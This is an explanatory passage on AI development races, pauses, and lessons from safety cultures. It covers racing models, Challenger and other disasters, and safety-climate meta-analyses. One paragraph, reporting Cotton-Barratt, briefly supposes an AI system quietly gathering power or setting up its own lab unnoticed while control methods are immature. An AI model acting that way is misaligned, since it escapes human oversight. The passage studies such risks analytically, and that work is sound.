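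Take two teams with enmity 1 and *μ* = 2. If they know nothing, the formula gives *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. If both know everything, the risk is 42%, because close races are common and the leader in a close race takes few precautions. The same formulas, still with *μ* = 2, give the following risks for other cases that Armstrong and colleagues plot:

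| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. A larger field then makes it more likely that one team is capable enough to win without skimping on safety. With enmity 1 and *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

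Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge raises the risk. They attribute this to weak or closely matched teams learning when cutting corners would benefit them. However, their model doesn't represent the passage of time. Teams choose their precautions once, and they can't learn by waiting or punish a rival for speeding up. The model explains why competitors might neglect safety but can't show whether a delay would help.

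### Rivals who can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds timing to the analysis. In its model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

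Whether the firms restrain themselves without a government depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low compared with the profit from moving faster, both race. If it is high, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and both racing forever is not. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

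In one of their examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the danger from racing is 0.9. A firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the firm race. If both firms started level and kept to the safe pace, each would get 0.4 by their formula, an outcome both would prefer but neither can reach alone.

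*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simpler two-player game, where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players can expect 59 points each, while an unsafe player facing a safe rival can expect 121.6 if no disaster wipes out the gains. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the chance of disaster is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both kinds of play are equilibria, and above that only safe play is. The exact percentages depend on the points in the game, but the order of these ranges is worrying, because a risk that society would find intolerable may still be too small to make selfish competitors hold back.

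Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. This also seems to contradict the finding that knowledge is dangerous, but firms in the 2013 model use information to decide how many corners to cut, while firms here use it to detect cheating and respond. Greater openness may therefore raise the risk if rivals have no understanding with each other, and be essential if they do. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where danger begins, which real developers do not.

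### How much speed competition adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of competition with illustrative numbers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three competing developers, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

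The gap arises because a developer that waits bears all the losses from waiting but receives only part of the benefit. Gan compares how much another month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the period, before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A competing developer requires 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the fear of losing a commercial prize to a rival.

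These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan also sets the strength of the commercial contest to make the developers race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that they really race that fast. It is more useful for comparing policies. On these assumptions, agreement among rivals would help much less if they agreed only to a short delay. If the common rule may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

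### When safety costs most

Delay may also be worth more at some stages than at others. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt analyzes this using the safety tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely instead of by the fastest route. For existential risk, he expects the tax to rise and then fall as AI becomes more powerful.

He expects the tax to be low for early systems that are about as good as people at research and planning. Such a system could not easily gather enough power to threaten humanity, or set up a leading AI laboratory of its own, without anyone noticing. He also expects the tax to be fairly low for mature systems far beyond human ability, because by then researchers should have learned general methods for building safe ones. The tax would peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. Systems would already be dangerous, but the methods for controlling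 them would still be immature. AI might also have automated much of capabilities research before it could automate safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, developers and governments need to be able to bear a high safety tax before the peak arrives. AI that speeds up safety research would lower the tax, and AI that helps rivals reach agreements would make it easier to bear. Slowing every stage equally would use up some of people's willingness to wait on the stages where delay helps least. He says he is not very confident in this picture, and he offers no measurements. His curve also may not apply to smaller accidents, which an ordinary system could cause if a hospital or a bank relied on it.

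### A pause in numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it is 30 months away. If nobody intervenes, people will use the capability without the safeguard for six months. A six-month pause in capability research moves the capability to month 30. What happens to the safeguard depends on how fast safety research goes during the pause:

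| Safety research during the pause | Capability arrives | Safeguard arrives | Exposed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 30 | Month 30 | 0 |
| Half speed | Month 30 | Month 33 | 3 |
| Stopped | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 |

Safety research might run at half speed during a pause because researchers have no newer models to study. A six-month pause would then produce only three months of progress, reducing the gap from six exposed months to three. In general, a pause of *P* months with safety research at a fraction *r* of its normal speed leaves 6 − *rP* exposed months. If research runs at half speed, closing the gap takes a 12-month pause, and if it stops altogether, no pause is long enough. If the risk of a serious accident were 1% in each exposed month, six exposed months would carry a risk of 5.9% and three months a risk of 3.0%.

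The example assumes that everyone knows both dates. If the safeguard turned out to need 36 months of work, a six-month pause would still leave six months unprotected, even with safeguard work continuing at full speed. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord said he prefers a moratorium to a pause for a related reason. A pause implies that development restarts automatically, whereas under a moratorium society has to decide to restart it and could first check whether the safeguard is ready.

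### Would a pause slow the right thing?

People who think safety research needs capable models would expect the result in the table's half-speed row, or worse, because some faults may appear only in advanced systems and can't be studied before those systems exist. The usual reply is that a pause also frees resources. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast when all the computing power for capability research is moved to safety. At that rate, a pause of less than three months would close the six-month gap in the illustration.

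Gan also tests whether waiting for stronger models before pausing would be better. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months. A 12-month pause still works best if it starts immediately, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete. The best time to start is then about nine months in, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if it starts immediately. Pausing very late is worse than not pausing at all, because a dangerous model is already in use and little of the danger still lies ahead. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to later ones, and on how productive safety research is. Gan points out that nobody has measured that productivity in terms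 of risk.

Another worry is that a pause leads to a later jump in capabilities, because chips and data centres keep accumulating and developers can restart research faster than they stopped. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. At those rates, a six-month pause at the start of the illustration would delay the dangerous capability by less than two months, to about month 26. More than four exposed months would remain even if safety research never slowed. The jump is smaller if the pause comes later, because less capability research is left to speed up.

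The remedy is to keep limiting capability research after the pause ends. Gan calculates that a developer that waits a year and then uses an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, for capability research would follow its original path exactly 12 months late. Much of the remaining computing power could go to safety research. This answers the objection in theory, but it replaces a temporary pause with a lasting limit, which regulators would have to monitor and developers would have more reason to resist.

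### Careless rivals and riskier use

The models of competition support the objection that cautious developers lose ground to careless ones. In Gan's model, when one developer slows alone to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so total risk falls much less than if the rule applied to everyone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause much longer than a year might give the lead to someone with weaker safeguards.

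But keeping a careful developer in front is not always safest. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can either deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the states are very hostile and the weaker one is close behind, the weaker one gambles by cutting corners. In that case, the risk they share falls when it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state has little chance of winning, the shared risk is lower while it stays behind. A leader that slows down could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

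The best reply to the problem of careless rivals is to bind them too, which requires a way to check that they comply. Ord told Wiblin that people dismiss verification too quickly, and suggested physical inspections, chips that report their location and matched reductions in computing power. These measures would suit rival states that control their own data centres. It is less clear who would inspect a developer in a country that refused to join, so careless rivals are still an objection to a pause by one company or one country.

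Some people also object that safer systems invite riskier use, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. If researchers make a dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may decide to deploy it, and the total risk can rise. Further improvements eventually lower the risk, because a state that has already decided to deploy gains nothing more from recklessness. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when states are very hostile, because such states are already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

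In Gan's model the effect is smaller. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and developers keep their old speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. When competing developers respond by moving faster, it falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the improvement is lost. Risk compensation is a better argument against relying on safety research alone than against slowing down, since a limit on speed would prevent developers from offsetting the improvement by moving faster.

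### The cost of waiting

Delay also has a downside when nothing goes wrong, because people wait longer for any benefits of the technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure disease and ageing. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if they survive its launch, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

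That figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, about 2.5% die each year. If the risk from launching is 20%, waiting another year benefits the average person only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is no more than a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very quickly, and it achieves too little if progress is very slow. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

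The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life, and objects that Bostrom does not discuss asking for their consent. Bostrom says he is considering only people now alive, and cites his earlier argument that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk and future people count. The two therefore disagree more about whose interests to count than about the arithmetic. Accidents that would not end humanity involve a more ordinary trade-off. A hospital that waits six months for a safer diagnostic system loses six months of better diagnoses, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the wait avoids.

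### Which technologies protect?

Differential technological development requires someone to decide which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Nielsen doubts that anyone can do this reliably in advance. Many analysts thought that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make a nuclear first strike more tempting, even though a shield sounds protective. Technology to cool the planet might limit climate change, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen has met well-informed people who think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others who think they are obviously dangerous.

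Nielsen's most telling example is Bostrom's original 2002 paper, in which Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify superintelligence that way, although he finds it plausible that it will prove essential for protection.

Nielsen says it is often fairly clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, and he gives aircraft safety engineering as an example of one that does. For new technologies, he recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different backgrounds. This suggests judging each AI safeguard against a named hazard instead of trying to decide whether a whole line of research is protective. A general slowdown would avoid the need for these judgments, but it would also delay technologies that protect people.

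## Case studies of disasters and of safe organisations

In the racing models, a team knowingly decides how much safety to give up, but people who testify after real disasters seldom remember making such a decision. The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later published memos, charts and testimony about the decision to launch.

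### The seals that were not supposed to burn

Each of Challenger's two booster rockets was a stack of steel sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster. Engineers had found in a 1977 test that pressure opened the joint, though they had expected it to close, and this could leave the backup ring unable to seal. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, doubted that this would matter, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought the design unacceptable. He wrote memos objecting to it in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed, and the commission found no reply to them.

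The space shuttle's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed its booster joints. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 53 thousandths of an inch of one ring, and nobody raised this at the review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that erosion could not exceed 90 thousandths. A ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so NASA accepted some erosion as a risk of flying. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in the joint next to the nozzle lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, leaving only the backup ring to hold the gas in.

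Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or explained why it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, all of which landed safely. The officials in charge of the whole launch did not know the constraint existed. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked the engineer who drafted the request why he wrote it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

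One of the safety checks was causing damage. Before a launch, technicians blew air into each joint to test the seal. They raised the pressure over the years because the putty that shielded the rings could hide a leak at lower pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints was raised in two steps, the share of flights with signs of damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Perrow had warned that safeguards can create hazards, but he was mostly concerned with interactions that nobody foresees. NASA and Thiokol knew about this hazard and accepted it to be sure the rings had passed their test.

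### The teleconference

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was below freezing, and cold rubber springs back slowly into a gap. In Thiokol's tests, a compressed ring kept contact with the moving metal at 100°F (38°C) and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C). At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the seals had to work within a fraction of a second. That evening Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

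George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. By his own later account, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

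Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. The change is easy to miss because asking for more data sounds rigorous whichever side has to provide it, but when there is little data, the side that has to prove its case will lose.

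The flight data linked ring damage to cold more strongly than it appeared on the call. Rings between the boosters' sections had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance of finding the four coldest flights among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The higher test pressure doesn't explain the pattern, because in the 15 flights after it rose, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and among the damaged flights alone, temperature did seem to make no difference. NASA and Thiokol never compared those flights with the undamaged ones. A manager who welcomed dissent might have listened to Boisjoly for longer, but would still have needed somebody to make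 that comparison.

Mulloy's manager decided not to report the argument to the next level of management. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call, which surprised the Rogers Commission. Thiokol's engineers had been raising the alarm for months, one of them in a memo that began "HELP!", but their warnings got no further than middle managers.

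### Managers' odds and engineers' odds

In his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Engineers also disagreed with one another about the main engines. Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300 and engineers at the company that made the engines put it at 1 in 10,000, while managers again said 1 in 100,000.

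The flights before the accident could not have settled the dispute, because even at the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the record of the whole programme. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI website, reports two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

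Feynman thought officials had misunderstood what a safety factor is. On a key earlier flight, the worst erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

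Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Cracks had appeared in the engines' turbine blades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the US, would have counted each crack as a failure, but some at NASA now argued for counting only a blade that broke. This is some of the best evidence in the inquiry, because it shows the same drift in a part that had not caused an accident.

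### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and flew 87 more missions without losing a shuttle. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights. Engineers who saw this strike on film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The investigation board found that engineers again had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, and it gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in causing the accident.

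NASA had therefore fixed the part that failed in 1986 but had not lastingly changed how its managers treated warnings, even after a public inquiry had described the problem in detail. Columbia is weaker as confirmation of the theory that Diane Vaughan drew from Challenger, because she worked with the board on its report, so the investigators already had a pattern to look for. The accident record also cannot show whether the shuttle became safer, because one loss in the first 25 flights and one in the next 110 are too few to compare.

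### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators could not tell what was happening because their instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had learned to handle everyday faults informally, without reporting them, so what they knew about the plant's oddities never reached anyone who could have analysed it.

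The operators at Chernobyl lacked information that the reactor's designers had. In 1983, physicists at another Soviet plant discovered that inserting the control rods to shut down a reactor could briefly increase its power. The designers promised changes but did not make them in time, and the Chernobyl staff did not know about the effect when they pressed the shutdown button in 1986. The IAEA's advisers described this in their revised account of the accident. A questioning attitude in the control room would have given little protection against a danger the staff did not know about.

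The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an outside check can lose its independence. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees acting for the US regulator, the FAA, had done much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. According to a congressional investigation cited by Barkett and colleagues, FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. After decades of mostly successful collaboration, the FAA trusted Boeing instead of checking its work.

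### Pressure without a rival

Competition with Airbus shaped the 737 MAX from the start. Boeing modified an old design because that was quicker and cheaper than developing a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, cite Challenger and Chernobyl as disasters that happened without competitive pressure. If they are right, organisations can fail badly even when they face no competition.

For Challenger, this is true only in a narrow sense. NASA was not racing a rival, but it had set itself a target of 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Rogers Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. Thiokol did have rivals. It had won the booster contract in 1973 largely because it was cheaper than three other companies, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's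 managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". One of those managers denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, so the effect of this pressure on that night's decision is partly inferred.

The claim fits Chernobyl better, since a Soviet power station had no commercial rivals. But its staff still had to fit safety around production. The test that led to the accident fell to the night shift because grid controllers, who needed the station's power that day, had delayed it for about nine hours.

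Slowing or removing rivals would therefore not be enough to give an AI developer time for safety. An international project with a monopoly, of the kind Forethought proposes, could still promise its funders a schedule it could not meet safely.

### Submarines and airliners

The US Navy set up SUBSAFE in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with everyone on board. The programme certifies that a submarine's hull and connected systems can keep water out. The principles listed in *Reflections on safety* include a questioning attitude, critical self-evaluation, continual training and a management structure with checks and balances. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. Schedule pressure was part of the reason it had not certified the Scorpion, which sank in 1968.

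Sixty years without a loss is still consistent, on the usual 5% standard, with an underlying rate of up to about one loss every 20 years. The Navy also improved its hardware, including the system that brings a flooding submarine to the surface, and later submarines were better in other ways. Nobody can separate the effect of the culture from the effect of these changes. The Scorpion, an uncertified submarine in the same navy, is a weak comparison because investigators never established why it sank. If one of its own torpedoes exploded, as some of them suspected, certifying the hull would not have saved it. SUBSAFE may also have succeeded partly because it has one main hazard and an agreed standard for controlling it, which AI developers mostly lack.

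Civil aviation relies more on reports. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. People are less afraid to report because NASA, which reads the reports, does not hand out penalties. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

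Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained more reliable engines, better simulators and cockpit alarms that warn of high ground and other aircraft. The number of reports doesn't measure how much the reporting system helped, because people also file more reports when they trust it more. The system misses some hazards entirely. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots had little chance to report concerns about the software that caused it, because Boeing had left the software out of their manuals.

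### From NASA to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms recur before disasters, and that all four are now present at AI developers:

| Mechanism | In earlier accidents | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like delays |
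| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived erosion made the next easier to approve | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy, where hierarchy and the division of labour block warnings | Three Mile Island's operators handled faults without reporting them | Safety teams work apart from product teams, and their findings may not affect a release |
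| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft | Developers write, run and enforce the tests that are meant to restrain them |

They think AI developers may be in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, which had mature procedures and decades of experience. Their main remedy is to reverse the burden of proof again. A developer would release a model in stages and need positive evidence of safety before each stage, and the people with authority to halt a release would not report to the people trying to ship it.

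Of the four parallels, the one about oversight has the strongest evidence, because anyone can read the developers' published policies and see who enforces them. Barkett and colleagues support the parallel about structural secrecy with public statements by safety researchers who resigned, and people who leave in protest may not be typical. Their evidence that the burden of proof has shifted is weaker still, because they cite theoretical work, including the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which contains no observations of any company.

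They also make the old cases look more alike than they were. They write that the burden of proof at NASA reversed gradually over years, but Lund testified that it happened in one evening. They say that people in all three organisations raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled, but by their own account, the operators at Three Mile Island had stopped reporting.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have no conclusive evidence, because the full record of such a process exists only after the disaster, and resignations and rewritten policies could equally be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did,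 but doubt that awareness is enough.

The case studies suggest a way to tell whether a developer is learning or drifting. Changes to its safety policy should follow new safety information if it is learning, whereas drift should produce more permissive changes that follow competitors' moves. Researchers could check this in the policies' public revision histories, although the reason for a change may be unclear if a rival's launch and a new safety finding come in the same month.

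### What case studies cannot count

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the Rogers Commission considered the Challenger accident predictable. Yet in 1983 the NASA official who approved flying without a reliable backup seal considered the boosters among the shuttle's least worrying parts, and on the night before the launch Boisjoly could not quantify his concerns. A reader who knows the outcome can pick the right worry out of hundreds. Documents written before the accident, such as Boisjoly's July 1985 memo warning of a catastrophe and loss of life, are a partial safeguard because hindsight could not have influenced what they said.

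A bigger problem is that investigators study the organisations that had disasters. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hazardous projects end in disaster, and that managers ignored serious warnings in nine of those ten. How much this matters depends on the other 990:

| Safe projects where managers also ignored warnings | Risk of disaster if they ignored warnings | Risk if they did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
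| 20% | 4.3% | 0.13% | 34 |
| 80% | 1.1% | 0.50% | 2.2 |

The nine case studies would read the same either way. Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights that landed, and if the seventh had landed too, nobody would have held an inquiry and those six would also be among the missing cases.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. They cite a review of 33 studies, which found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to oil and gas. They take this as a sign that the process is built into organisations that manage risk under competition. But if it is that common, most organisations that have it will not have a catastrophe, and finding it at an AI developer would be little help in judging how likely an accident is. To estimate that, researchers need to measure culture at many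 organisations before anyone knows which will have accidents.

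## Statistical studies and trials of safety culture in other industries

Unlike disaster investigators, safety climate researchers study ordinary workplaces, good and bad, and check whether accidents are rarer where employees think safety comes first. They have surveyed tens of thousands of people in factories, hospitals, mines and fire stations. Fewer researchers have tried to change a workplace's safety climate and then counted accidents, which is a stronger test.

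### How researchers survey safety climate

A climate survey asks employees how far they agree with statements about safety, usually on a five-point scale. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, distinguish two types. Universal surveys use statements that apply to any workplace, such as "Safety is given a high priority by management". Industry-specific surveys use statements about a particular job, such as "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety" for lorry drivers. The lorry drivers' statement is probably more revealing, because drivers have to judge whether the company puts another goal ahead of safety.

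Researchers can compare each person's score with that person's accidents, or average the scores of a team, site or company and compare the average with the group's accident rate. The average is closer to what people mean by culture, because culture is shared. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, counted averaged answers as a group's climate only if the group's members agreed closely enough.

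Some surveys also include questions about things other than safety climate. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues had four judges check 29 surveys, and the most common off-topic questions were about how dangerous the job was. Firefighters whose chief puts safety first will still call their job dangerous and be hurt more often than office workers. Including such questions makes safety climate look more closely tied to injuries than it is.

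### How strong the link is

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They express the link as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Here a negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents, and zero means no link. The three reviews found the following:

| What the review compared | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' scores and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
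| Individuals' scores and accidents (Jiang and colleagues) | 47 samples, 29,003 people | −0.14 |
| Individuals' scores and earlier injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 32 samples, 16,011 people | −0.16 |
| Group averages and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Group averages and earlier injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 10 samples, 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Group averages and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 11 samples, 448 groups | −0.24 |

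The reviews draw on overlapping sets of studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. They agree that there is a link and that it is stronger for groups than for individuals, although the group results are based on a few hundred groups.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that goes along with variation in climate. That share is 15% for a correlation of −0.39, 6% for −0.24 and 2% for −0.14. If workplaces are divided into a half with better climates and a half with worse ones, and both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that 42% of the better half will have an injury rate above the median, compared with 58% of the worse half. An inspector who used this division to guess which workplaces had above-median injury rates would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

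When accidents are rare, a large effect can also look trivial if it is measured by share of variance. Suppose half of all workers have careful employers and 1% of them are injured each year, while the other half have careless employers and 2% are injured. Careless employers double the risk, yet the correlation between type of employer and injury is only 0.04, so type of employer explains less than 0.2% of the variance in injuries. The weak correlations for individuals therefore don't prove that culture matters little.

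Christian and colleagues found that the link between employees' views of their managers and accidents was, if anything, stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records than when employees reported their own. They therefore saw little sign that the link arose simply because disgruntled employees complain about their managers and report more accidents in the same questionnaire.

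The figures for individuals are also consistent with climate affecting accidents by changing what people do. Climate correlates 0.49 with safe behaviour, such as following procedures and raising concerns, and safe behaviour correlates −0.31 with accidents. If climate affected accidents only through behaviour, the correlation between climate and accidents should be about 0.49 × −0.31, or −0.15, which is almost exactly what the reviews found. But the correlation between behaviour and accidents comes from only six samples, and the expected result would be the same if accidents changed behaviour and behaviour changed climate.

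### Whether injuries shape climate

An employee who sees a colleague break an arm may rate the company's safety lower in the next survey. Beus and colleagues argue that many studies had unintentionally measured this effect. Researchers had surveyed employees about safety climate and then counted injuries from the preceding months or years, because those records already existed.

The reviews disagree about whether the link between safety climate and accidents is stronger when researchers measure climate first and count accidents afterwards. An influential 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found a stronger link in the six studies that did this. Later reviews quote her figure as −0.33 or −0.35, compared with −0.22 in 25 studies that counted earlier accidents. But Clarke combined results for individuals and groups. Beus and colleagues analysed them separately and found a slightly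 weaker link between group climate and later injuries (−0.24) than between earlier injuries and group climate (−0.29). With so few samples, that difference is too small to mean much.

Jiang and colleagues, who looked only at individuals, found weaker support for the claim that safety culture reduces accidents. After they adjusted for the type of survey and the riskiness of the industry, correlations with accidents were about 0.13 closer to zero when the survey came before the accidents rather than after. Since the average correlation was only −0.14, much of the link for individuals may come from injuries changing people's opinions about safety.

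Even a survey taken before the injuries does not show what caused them. Worn machines in an old factory may have injured workers last year, which lowered the factory's safety climate score this year, and the same machines will probably injure more workers next year. The score would predict next year's injuries even if the managers' attitude made no difference.

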